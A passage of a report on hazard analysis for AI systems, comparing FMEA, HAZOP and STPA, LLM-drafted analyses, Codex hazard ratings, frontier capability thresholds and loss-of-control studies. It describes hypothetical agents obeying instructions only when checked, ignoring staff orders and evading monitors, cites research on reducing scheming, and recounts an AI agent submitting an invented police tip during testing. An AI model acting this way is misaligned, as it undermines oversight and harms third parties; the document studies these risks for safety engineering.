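Measuring that share requires a source of hazards other than the analysts. Two British hospital studies used incident reports, although neither concerned machine-learning software. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked two FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) did the same for lung radiotherapy.

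| Study | Incidents checked | Covered by the FMEA | What the FMEA missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 (59%) | Seven omitted doses, two wrong routes of administration |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 (66%) | Six delays, three scheduling problems, four others |

Omitted doses were the most common incidents in the antibiotic study, yet both teams of hospital staff missed them. In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "no" to "give the dose" would have directly prompted the team to consider this failure.

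Even these percentages do not measure the share of real hazards found, because staff reported incidents voluntarily and a hazard that has not yet caused an incident cannot appear in the records. In the radiotherapy study, 34 of the 38 incidents were near misses or minor departures from procedure, so the comparison provides almost no information about rare disasters. The antibiotic incidents happened in the three years before the analysis, and some team members may have remembered them.

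The radiotherapy study also shows how much analysts can disagree. Seven people scored 34 proposed failure modes on ten-point scales for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For half the failure modes, their scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. They settled these differences at a meeting, but another group might have settled them differently.

Such disagreements matter because many FMEA teams multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. If two scores are 8, raising the third from 3 to 8 raises the product from 192 to 512. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores because the steps on each scale have no fixed size. A one-point rise in severity adds 64 to the product when the other scores are both 8, but only 24 when they are 3 and 8.

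The radiotherapy FMEA took 29.5 staff hours, almost half of them from the facilitator, and produced 36 failure modes. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite estimates for other radiotherapy FMEAs ranging from 30 to 258 hours, with 409 failure modes in the largest. The 10 to 12 hours for each text-to-image analysis are lower than any of these figures, but they count only the lead author's time.

### What a better comparison would need

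A stronger study would compare the analysis with later incidents. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot of this kind, in which software linked new incident reports to an existing FMEA for more than 15 months and the analysts identified 16 additional failure modes.

A comparison of methods for a learned component would need more control:

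1. Several independent teams use each method, with the same information and the same number of hours.
2. They date and lock their lists before the product enters service, and record the version of the model.
3. The operator collects incidents and near misses from system logs and audits as well as from voluntary reports.
4. Assessors who do not know which method produced a list decide whether it predicted each incident. They agree beforehand how specific a match must be, so that "wrong output" does not count as predicting a missed pedestrian.

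The study would also need many incidents. With 13 matches out of 22, the true share could plausibly be between about 39 and 77 percent. To distinguish a method that predicts 60 percent of incidents from one that predicts 75 percent, researchers would need roughly 150 incidents for each method, perhaps fewer if they checked the same incidents against both lists. Serious accidents are too rare for this, so most of the evidence would have to come from near misses.

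Until incidents accumulate, the overlap between independent teams' hazard lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. If one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. If both teams tend to notice the same hazards, the true total is higher.

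### A first draft for less than two dollars

Since effort is such a common complaint, several groups have tried having a language model write the first draft. Hong, Timperley and Kästner propose this in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, and demonstrate it on a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o for suggestions at each step of a modified STPA:

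| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders | 20 |
| Losses | 145 |
| Hazards before merging | 1,159 |
| Hazards after merging | 50 |
| Hazards for which they explored controls | 3 |

Generating the 1,159 hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2, but reading them all at one minute each would take a developer 19 hours. That is longer than Rismani and colleagues spent on a whole STPA of one scope. Merging makes the list manageable, but the model helped with that step too, so a reviewer who sees only the final 50 has to trust that no important hazard was lost.

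One published hazard is that the "system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This combines damage to nature with danger to hikers, which need different controls. It is the most obviously dangerous of the four examples that Hong and colleagues print, but they did not pursue it. The three hazards they pursued were poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. The last two are missing features, which STPA would normally treat as gaps in control.

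The exercise did produce a useful correction. When Hong and colleagues examined their new design for unsafe control actions, they noticed that nothing ensured an operator would look at the dashboard. They present the work as a position paper and did not compare the draft with one that people had written without a language model.

### Making the model answer every prompt

A language model can skip parts of a long analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary code. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The code then creates four slots for every control action, one for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply.

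Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording, overconfident claims and unverified standards. If a check reports an error, the tool withholds the PDF version until an engineer fixes the problem or records a reason for overriding the check.

Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. From the same descriptions, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The code guarantees four questions about each listed control action, so these averages correspond to about 11 control actions for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. The length of the list depends largely on the model. Nobody has checked whether the longer lists contain more real hazards or more repetition. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

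Repeat runs were fairly consistent. For four of the models, the number of unsafe control actions varied by no more than 12 percent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system. A model can still leave out the same hazard every time. The tool can also obscure omissions. When eight answers from another model were cut off, the tool noted the problem in its records but entered the answers as "not applicable", so a reviewer who skipped those entries would have missed eight unanswered questions.

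The main experiment tested how the model behaves under pressure. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests intended to provoke faults such as invented citations and skipped prompts. They graded the answers from 0 to 2:

| Instructions to the model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No added principles | 1.03 |
| General principles about being helpful, harmless and honest | 1.05 |
| 21 principles specific to safety analysis | 1.85 |

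Specific instructions clearly helped with these faults, but neither they nor the automatic checks ensure that the content is right. For the warehouse truck, a model might write "the brake controller shall apply the brakes within 200 milliseconds when a person is less than 2 metres away". This requirement has a measurable condition, a deadline and a responsible controller. But at 2 metres per second the truck travels 0.4 metres before braking and another 2 metres while stopping, so it could still hit the person.

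Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on the tool itself and derived eight rules for its use, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. An early experiment suggested that the tool found more of these rules in its own design when given fuller instructions. In a more controlled repeat, it found six with no added principles and three with the full set. They report both results, and the difference is a useful warning against relying on a single run.

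### Scenarios built from incident reports

HaGen, the tool in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, drafts hazard scenarios based on past events. The analyst chooses an outcome, such as a crew diverting to another airport. HaGen then generates contributing factors, such as weather and flight phase, and a short account of how they led to the outcome. It also points to similar cases in NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports.

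Mascia and colleagues tested three small language models in 12 configurations, with 200 attempts in each. In the configuration they chose, 13 percent of the scenarios were invalid, meaning they had the wrong format, a forbidden value or the wrong outcome. In a second version, a search algorithm chooses the factors and the language model writes only the account. This version produced no invalid scenarios.

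A valid scenario can still be nonsense, so they also measured realism by comparing each scenario with 1,993 reports they had set aside. For two sets of factors A and B, the distance is:

d = 1 − (number of factors in both A and B) / (number of factors in A or B)

Each scenario's score was its distance to the closest report, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means nothing in common. The chosen configuration averaged 0.54. The same model without example reports in its prompt averaged 0.80, although only 4 percent of its scenarios were invalid.

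The measure gives higher scores to events that resemble existing reports, so an impossible event can score well if it combines common factors. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that a real but new hazard can score badly because no report resembles it, and that voluntary reports under-represent catastrophic events. A new learned component, such as Pai's detector of No Entry signs, may have few relevant reports.

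A more basic problem is that HaGen's plausibility score is defined inconsistently. The score depends on how many combinations of a scenario's factors have occurred before with the same outcome. The paper gives two formulas for it and treats them as equal, but in its own two-factor example, one gives 1.5 and the other gives 2/3. An analyst would need to know which formula produced a score before using it to rank scenarios.

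### Who catches the errors

All three projects leave the final judgement to people. Hong and colleagues expect developers to assess relevance and severity, but warn that those without safety training may do this superficially. Tetteh and colleagues want a qualified reviewer to remain involved, and Mascia and colleagues want the same for HaGen's scenarios.

None of them tested whether this review works. Hong and colleagues judged the suggestions for their own example, Tetteh and colleagues had no scores from practising safety engineers, and Mascia and colleagues had no expert ratings. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites substantial research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. This bias could easily affect a reviewer who has 183 neatly formatted entries to approve.

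*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automotive hazard analysis, found that language models often identify the main malfunction but leave out circumstances such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. A reader can easily miss these omissions, because "Car brakes too late for a pedestrian" seems complete without any mention of a wet road. The models also frequently misjudged how well a driver could control the situation. An error of one class in that rating can change the integrity level, as with Qualcomm's hands-off motorway feature.

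A direct test of human review would need fairly few resources. Researchers could take an analysis that experts have already checked, add some false hazards, remove some real ones, and ask safety engineers to correct it. A second group would analyse the same system without a draft, in the same number of hours. The researchers should separately count the false hazards that remain and the real hazards still missing, because a reviewer can question a listed hazard but has to think of a missing one unaided.

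## A code-writing model and the general-purpose models that followed

A language model can be the subject of a hazard analysis as well as a tool for drafting one. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) analysed Codex, an OpenAI model that turned written requests into computer programs. OpenAI had trained it on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Other companies' software could send it requests through an API, and programmers could use it through GitHub's assistant, Copilot. The team did the analysis at OpenAI, so they were assessing their employer's product.

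### Why the Codex team tested capabilities first

Hazard analysts usually know roughly what a component can do and how it fails, but Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody knew this about Codex. They therefore tested what Codex could do before listing its hazards, because a model that can design flight-control software from a short request has different hazards from one that can only complete a single function.

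The evaluation of Codex took its criteria from formal specification, which states precisely what a program must do. Codex did fairly well with two or three variables that depended on one another but struggled with four or more. It never produced a correct program when the task required several processes to run at once and stay synchronised. It could write a single function or module but struggled to design a program made of several.

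These findings are now dated. By 2026, researchers were analysing coding agents that write, run and submit changes to an AI company's own software. The findings still matter because Khlaaf and colleagues based their likelihood ratings on them, and those ratings went out of date as models improved.

### Six sources, four losses and a risk index

The team considered six possible sources of hazards: applications, alignment (how far the model does what its user intends), system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They based the format of their ratings on the military standard MIL-STD-882E, but considered the usual severity classes too narrow for language models. Their wider definitions include four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and "consequential error", where false information leads someone to make a damaging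 decision.

Severity and likelihood together give a risk index, such as 2B, which determines who may accept the risk:

| Severity | A. Frequent | B. Probable | C. Occasional | D. Remote | E. Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Management review |
| 2. Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review |
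| 3. Major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review | Management review |
| 4. Minor | Management review | Management review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The severity classes overlap. Class 1, the catastrophic class, includes any "direct harm", which the team defines broadly enough to cover emotional injury and property damage. An abusive message that upsets one person for an afternoon therefore fits both class 1 and class 4, which covers injuries with no long-term effect.

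Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample entries:

| Field | Dangerous systems | Biased code | Copied bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Application | Application | Alignment |
| Hazard | State actors or others can build safety-critical systems without restraint | Codex writes code that harms or favours some groups | Codex writes faulty code when the prompt contains faults |
| Trigger | User describes a weapons or aerospace system, and Codex writes part of it | User asks for code that classifies people by gender or another sensitive trait | Programmer enters a prompt with a bug, and Copilot adds more |
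| Effect | Deaths of civilians and military personnel | Application assumes two genders and misgenders people | Insecure software exposes its users |
| Initial index | 1E | 2B | 2B |
| Controls | Limit requests; limit generation of helper functions | Usage policies; blocked outputs; documentation; data curation | Automatic code analysis; targeted training; documentation |
| Index after controls | 3E | 2C | 2C |
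| Verification | Continuous evaluation of capabilities | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures); continuous evaluation | Red teaming; human evaluation |

The first entry is rated improbable only because Codex could not yet do the work. If a later model raised the likelihood to remote, the index would become 1D and senior managers would have to decide. At 1C, the company would have to stop operations. The rating is therefore valid for only one version of the model, and the continuous evaluation in the last row is essential.

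The controls in this entry lower the severity from catastrophic to major, which is hard to justify. A limit on requests might slow someone building a weapon, but the finished weapon would be just as deadly. The change also has no practical effect, since 1E and 3E both call for management review.

The other two entries start at 2B, where the company should stop operations, and end at 2C, where senior managers may accept the risk. The case for release thus depends on lowering the likelihood by one step, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of each control is an open question. In 2023, Khlaaf used the biased-code hazard as an informal example and, without mentioning any controls, rated it "occasional", which is below the level at which operations should stop.

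The team divides its mitigations into two groups. Developers could apply some at once:

- documentation of the model's limits, including whether anyone has certified it for safety-critical code;
- limits on requests, filters on outputs and monitoring for unusual use;
- automatic checks of the generated code;
- an interface that highlights generated code or adds delays, so that programmers do not accept bad suggestions without reading them.

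Other mitigations need research or long-term investment, such as building a model whose output follows the grammar of the programming language, removing code libraries that make surveillance or cyberattacks cheaper from the training data, and studying the effects on jobs. Khlaaf and colleagues do not rank the mitigations, because costs and capabilities differ between systems. They recommend reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety law that requires weighing the benefit of each further measure against its cost.

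### A model with no stated use

In her 2023 paper, Khlaaf argues that the Codex method's hazard sources are too general to lead analysts to hazards systematically, and that it is unclear how anyone would repeat the analysis across many applications.

Unlike Codex, general-purpose models have no main purpose. Whether a wrong answer is a hazard depends on where someone uses it. An incorrect number that does little harm in a pub quiz could cause a fatal overdose in a prescription. Analysts need to know which uses to consider before they can complete a list of hazards, so they cannot complete one for a model with no stated use. Khlaaf concludes that the number of applications makes the risk of such models "intractable" to evaluate.

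Her remedy is an operational design domain for AI, adapted from automated driving. Analysts choose an application and then fill in the same fields for each hazard. One of her examples is a classifier that looks for skin cancer:

| Field | Options | Entry for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 areas, including health, law and finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | End users, people described in the data, data labellers, human supervisors and others | End user |
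| Vector (where the problem enters) | Training data, model, interface and others | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | 19 options, including race, age and disability | Race |
| Assets | Data, computing power, staff, money and others | Data |

The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups, so the classifier may miss a cancer on darker skin. Another of Khlaaf's entries concerns data labellers who suffer lasting distress from reading hateful text. The "users and agents" field is useful because an analysis limited to the finished product would miss this harm.

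Khlaaf asks analysts to consider how all the categories interact. Even at the broadest level, one application has 5,320 combinations of eight kinds of user, five vectors, 19 characteristics and seven assets. Many would be irrelevant, but someone has to decide which. The paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood.

The fields also set a less precise boundary than a car's design domain. A car can measure its speed, check that it is on a motorway, and disable self-driving elsewhere. It is unclear whether "human health" covers a question about a child's dose of paracetamol, and the system would need another classifier to recognise such questions.

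Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a general model. A commercial objection is that customers pay for one model that can answer complaints, summarise contracts and write code, and they will find uses that the developer never listed. Khlaaf does not discuss this objection directly, but a comparison with aviation suggests an answer. Authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

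That is reasonable for a hospital that builds a dosing tool on a general model, because the hospital can define the use and assess it. It does not help someone at home who asks an unrestricted chatbot about a dose. Only the developer could have assessed that use, and the developer did not know about it.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Leading developers also keep the list short by naming a few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, rather than listing uses. They test each model for these capabilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The main examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

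Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 shows how a threshold works. *Claude 4 You*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the company's announcement that it had activated its AI Safety Level 3 measures. One set made the model's weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal. The other was meant to limit misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected it to block only a very narrow set of topics.

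Developers also publish arguments about particular threats. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic argues that its models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions are central. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

These frameworks start with capability tests, as the Codex team did. But Khlaaf and colleagues then recorded triggers, effects and controls for each hazard, while the frameworks set capability thresholds and largely treat the capability itself as the hazard. Thresholds work best for threats such as weapons development, where a model that lacks the ability can do little harm, and poorly for harms that need only ordinary abilities.

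Lawmakers have started to require such frameworks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) reports that California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. Both cover loss of control, but Carlucci and colleagues find that neither defines it fully enough for consistent oversight.

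The EU code describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This resembles a hazard in the sense of a dangerous state, and a developer could test part of it by measuring how long a shutdown takes. The code then lists possible origins, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. An STPA analyst would record these as causes.

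### Objections from safety-case researchers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its use) that AI researchers have proposed for advanced models. The three, who work on safety at the University of York, think the AI versions use the name but leave out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues object first to how these safety cases choose hazards. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, considers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a known problem such as a badly specified goal can cause small or enormous harms, and Feakins and colleagues see no clear point at which it becomes a hazard and no agreement on who should decide.

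Their second objection is that many of the proposed cases rely on evidence gathered late in development, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests before release found no dangerous behaviour. Engineers justify the safety of an aircraft engine by citing design decisions made years earlier as well as bird-strike tests. For a language model, the equivalent decisions include which weapons-related texts to leave out of the training data.

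Feakins and colleagues outline how a developer might record this. The training data contain information about weapons, and the developer cannot remove all of it. Training on human feedback reduces harmful answers but does not eliminate them, so the developer adds further training in applying safety rules. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Whether the remaining rate is acceptable depends on how scheming was measured and how often people will use the model.

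Feakins and colleagues compare developers' capability levels with the integrity levels of older industries. Both determine how much protection a system needs. A car's integrity level is based on a particular hazard in particular driving situations and follows an industry standard, whereas each developer sets its own capability levels, starting from what the model can do in any setting. Feakins and colleagues recommend common standards for the hazards behind these levels.

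Their example partly has the problem they describe. They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, then choose "CBRN capabilities" (the weapons threats above) and "deceptive alignment" as their two hazardous events. The first is an ability and the second is a property of the model, and neither specifies what would have to happen before anyone was hurt.

### Loss of control as a control problem

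STPA can describe such events because it requires analysts to state who commands what and when a command becomes unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* had already applied the method to an advanced AI system, mainly to prevent the loss of proprietary information. Two later groups studied loss of control.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts to help analysts think of loss scenarios. Its example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to find bomb threats in chat messages. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents.

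| Step | Barrett and colleagues: chat monitoring | Carlucci and colleagues: coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Death or severe injury; harm to people from false alarms | L-1: loss of proprietary information; L-6: loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure |
| Hazard | Agent leaves a bomb threat unflagged | H-4: safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
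| Unsafe control action | Staff do not correct the agent | Oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output |
| Loss scenario | Agent predicts which results staff will check, and follows instructions only for those | Team sees the danger, but its decision procedure takes too long |

In another of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, staff order the agent to flag every message that contains a certain word. The agent ignores the order because its experience indicates that this would overwhelm them with false alarms. Staff notice and force it to comply, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. The corrective command is unsafe because the staff misunderstand the situation.

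The prompts cover one simple arrangement, with human controllers and an AI system already in operation. Barrett and colleagues exclude groups of AI systems, malicious people and models that modify themselves, and they leave open whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than people. They did not compare the framework with other methods. Their worked table lists broken constraints on commands as hazards, although under the STPA handbook, an inadequate command would be a cause.

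Carlucci and colleagues defined six losses and eight hazards. Their late-stop example uses a 30-minute monitoring delay described in their public sources. Even if every part of the system worked as designed, an agent making one change a minute would make 30 changes before the alert, and more while people decided what to do.

They also used two related methods. One is System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is used to find gaps in a plan for controlling a system. Carlucci and colleagues assembled such a plan from developers' frameworks and the law, and their analysis produced about 50 findings. For example, the public documents name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. They point out that the companies may have assigned this power privately.

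With the other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look for danger in the normal variation of everyday work. Monitors set up for one model may be unsuitable when the company installs a more capable one. The Codex rating of 1E has the same weakness. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

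None of this shows that the problems exist at a particular company. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and they declined to rank the hazards because they could not estimate severity or likelihood. They used a language model to draft candidate loss scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed the results. FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

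### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic judges that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, buying anything, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The model submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide, in which it claimed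 to remember "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

The incident could appear in a hazard log as follows. The facts come from these accounts, while the wording of the hazard, the rating and the proposed controls are illustrative:

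| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | AI agent can send invented statements to an outside organisation without anyone checking them |
| Possible harm | Police waste time or suspect an innocent person; distress to the victim's family |
| Causes | Test used live pages chosen at random; instructions did not forbid forms; model invented a witness account |
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Initial risk | Major (class 3 on the Codex scale); likelihood depends on how many test runs reached a live form |
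| Control in place | Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations |
| Proposed controls | Run tests on copies of websites; block every submission to a site not on an approved list; alert staff the same day |
| Verification | Anthropic to confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour |
| Status | Open, October 2026 |
| Risk acceptance | None recorded |

Capability thresholds would not have produced this entry, because filling in a web form is an ordinary skill. A test like the one for Codex might even have recorded the completed form as a success. An analyst using FMEA would also have struggled to find the hazard, since the browser, the form and the model all worked normally.

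The team could have found the hazard with HAZOP if it had stated the intention as "perform an example task without affecting anyone outside the company". Applying the guide word "other than" to that sentence leads to a task that does affect someone. STPA is more direct. "Submit form" is a command, and one of the four standard questions is when the agent should not give it. An obvious answer is "when the page belongs to a live service whose staff act on what they receive". The question about late commands would also have led the team to ask how soon anyone would notice.

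The analysts would not have needed to think of a murder inquiry, because a rule that blocks all submissions works equally well for police tips, job applications and tax forms. In this respect the problem is easier than the one with the warehouse truck, where engineers had to think of a person lying on the floor before they could test for one.

An analysis could still have missed the hazard, depending on its choice of boundary. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around the developer's organisation and define losses from the developer's point of view. Neither of the two losses they concentrate on includes harm to a police department. Khlaaf's fields would have exposed a different weakness, because a test on random pages has no single application to enter in the first field.

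Blocking submissions is also practical only in a test, since customers may want an agent to fill in forms for them. According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. But ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that detect bad behaviour.

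### Outside auditors by the end of December

Anthropic found and published the false tip itself, but outsiders may soon play a larger part in such checks. On 3 December 2026, the White House's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. The agreement is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing the deadline, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

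*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are to apply are ready. They could begin with the operational figures that Carlucci and colleagues lacked, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the share of agent activity that anyone monitors, and the number of code changes waiting for each human reviewer.

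## What a certifier or regulator needs from the record

Like an aviation authority, the auditors that American AI companies have agreed to hire will have to judge a hazard analysis mostly from its record, because they did not carry it out themselves. Most rules about such records are specific to one industry. The main exception is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in many regulated products.

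### Duties that cut across industries

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider (usually the developer) to run a risk management system for the whole life of the product. The provider first identifies and analyses "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 9*). The provider then estimates the risks, reduces them, and updates the analysis with data from use. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be acceptable.

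The article does not specify a method, so a provider could use FMEA, STPA or a list drawn up in a single meeting. The Act does not define "hazard". It mentions foreseeable misuse in the step on estimating risks but not in the step on identifying them, so a provider who read the steps literally could estimate the risk of misuse without first looking for the ways it might happen.

Article 11, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. An amending law of 8 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets smaller companies use a simplified form, which the bodies that assess products must accept. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some duties where a product's own legislation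 gives equal protection. Articles 9 and 11 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are in a separate group of products.

Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. According to their *AI Risk Management* (2026), the process is meant to help providers "identify the hazards associated with the AI systems". The draft has a clause on identifying hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, and an annex of examples. According to its introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify an acceptable level.

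The draft keeps the broad definition of a hazard from ISO/IEC Guide 51 but widens the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even when the person suffers no other damage. The loss of privacy in the sepsis analysis, which has no clear place in a medical risk management file, would therefore count as harm. Under the notes, a cyber threat can be either a hazard or the cause of one, so two teams could classify the same threat differently.

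For functional safety there is also ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. It covers learned software inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop it under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** it does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods to make up the difference.
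- **Class III:** engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of such methods.

The warehouse truck's detector would be in Class II at best. The National Academies cite the report when they describe safe designs as combining inherently safe elements, safeguards and predictable human interaction. A technical report cannot set requirements, so this one does not oblige anyone to search for hazards in a particular way. ISO and IEC have been developing a follow-up, the TS 22440 series, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, so the series could require more of developers.

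| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024; information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Still in development in 2025 |

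The Commission requested the European standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, a deadline that was later extended. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025. A presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which is more plausible because the request was renewed in mid-2025. By October 2026 only the quality management standard had appeared. According to the briefing, the delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026.

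The risk management draft entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*), and the German consultation closed on 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Under an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards, a standard can be published without a final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If CEN and CENELEC use the measure here, any weakness that reviewers find in the hazard identification clause could stay in the first edition. The Commission would still check the published standard before giving it legal effect (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A provider who follows a standard with that effect is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

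### A reason to believe the list is complete enough

A hazard is "reasonably foreseeable" if a competent team with the developer's information would have found it, so a reviewer can check for such hazards without expecting the analysis to cover every possible one. Uber's analysis would have failed this test because it omitted jaywalkers, whom the company's own operators routinely met.

Most records show which method the analysts used and that they finished the worksheet. A medical risk management file shows a little more, because ISO 14971 has a step, "completeness of risk control", in which the manufacturer checks that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified. The European draft has a clause of the same name. Such a check does not detect hazards that nobody identified.

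Checklists can set a minimum. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a "Check List for AI Risks Management" among the documents that the European committee plans to write. A common list would make gross omissions easy to spot, though some teams may stop looking for hazards once they have completed it.

What the records lack is an estimate of what is missing. The overlap between two independent teams' lists can provide one before the product enters service. After that, the operator can use a formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised:

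chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total incidents

If a warehouse records 120 near misses and three kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind is about 3/120, or 2.5 percent. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely someone sorts the incidents into kinds. It does not measure severity, so a kind that has not yet occurred could be fatal.

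The National Academies note that, at the time of approval, the developer still has to assume that the training data vary in all the important ways that new situations will. A good record would state that assumption and specify what evidence from service would show it to be wrong.

### A defensible likelihood

Approaches to likelihood in the cases so far range from Pai's rate, derived from an official limit, to the Codex team's judgement. A reviewer can defend a figure such as "99 percent accurate" only if the record also includes the definition of a trial, the mix of test inputs, the number of failures and whether the trials were independent. The figure should be an upper bound on the failure rate, not the observed rate.

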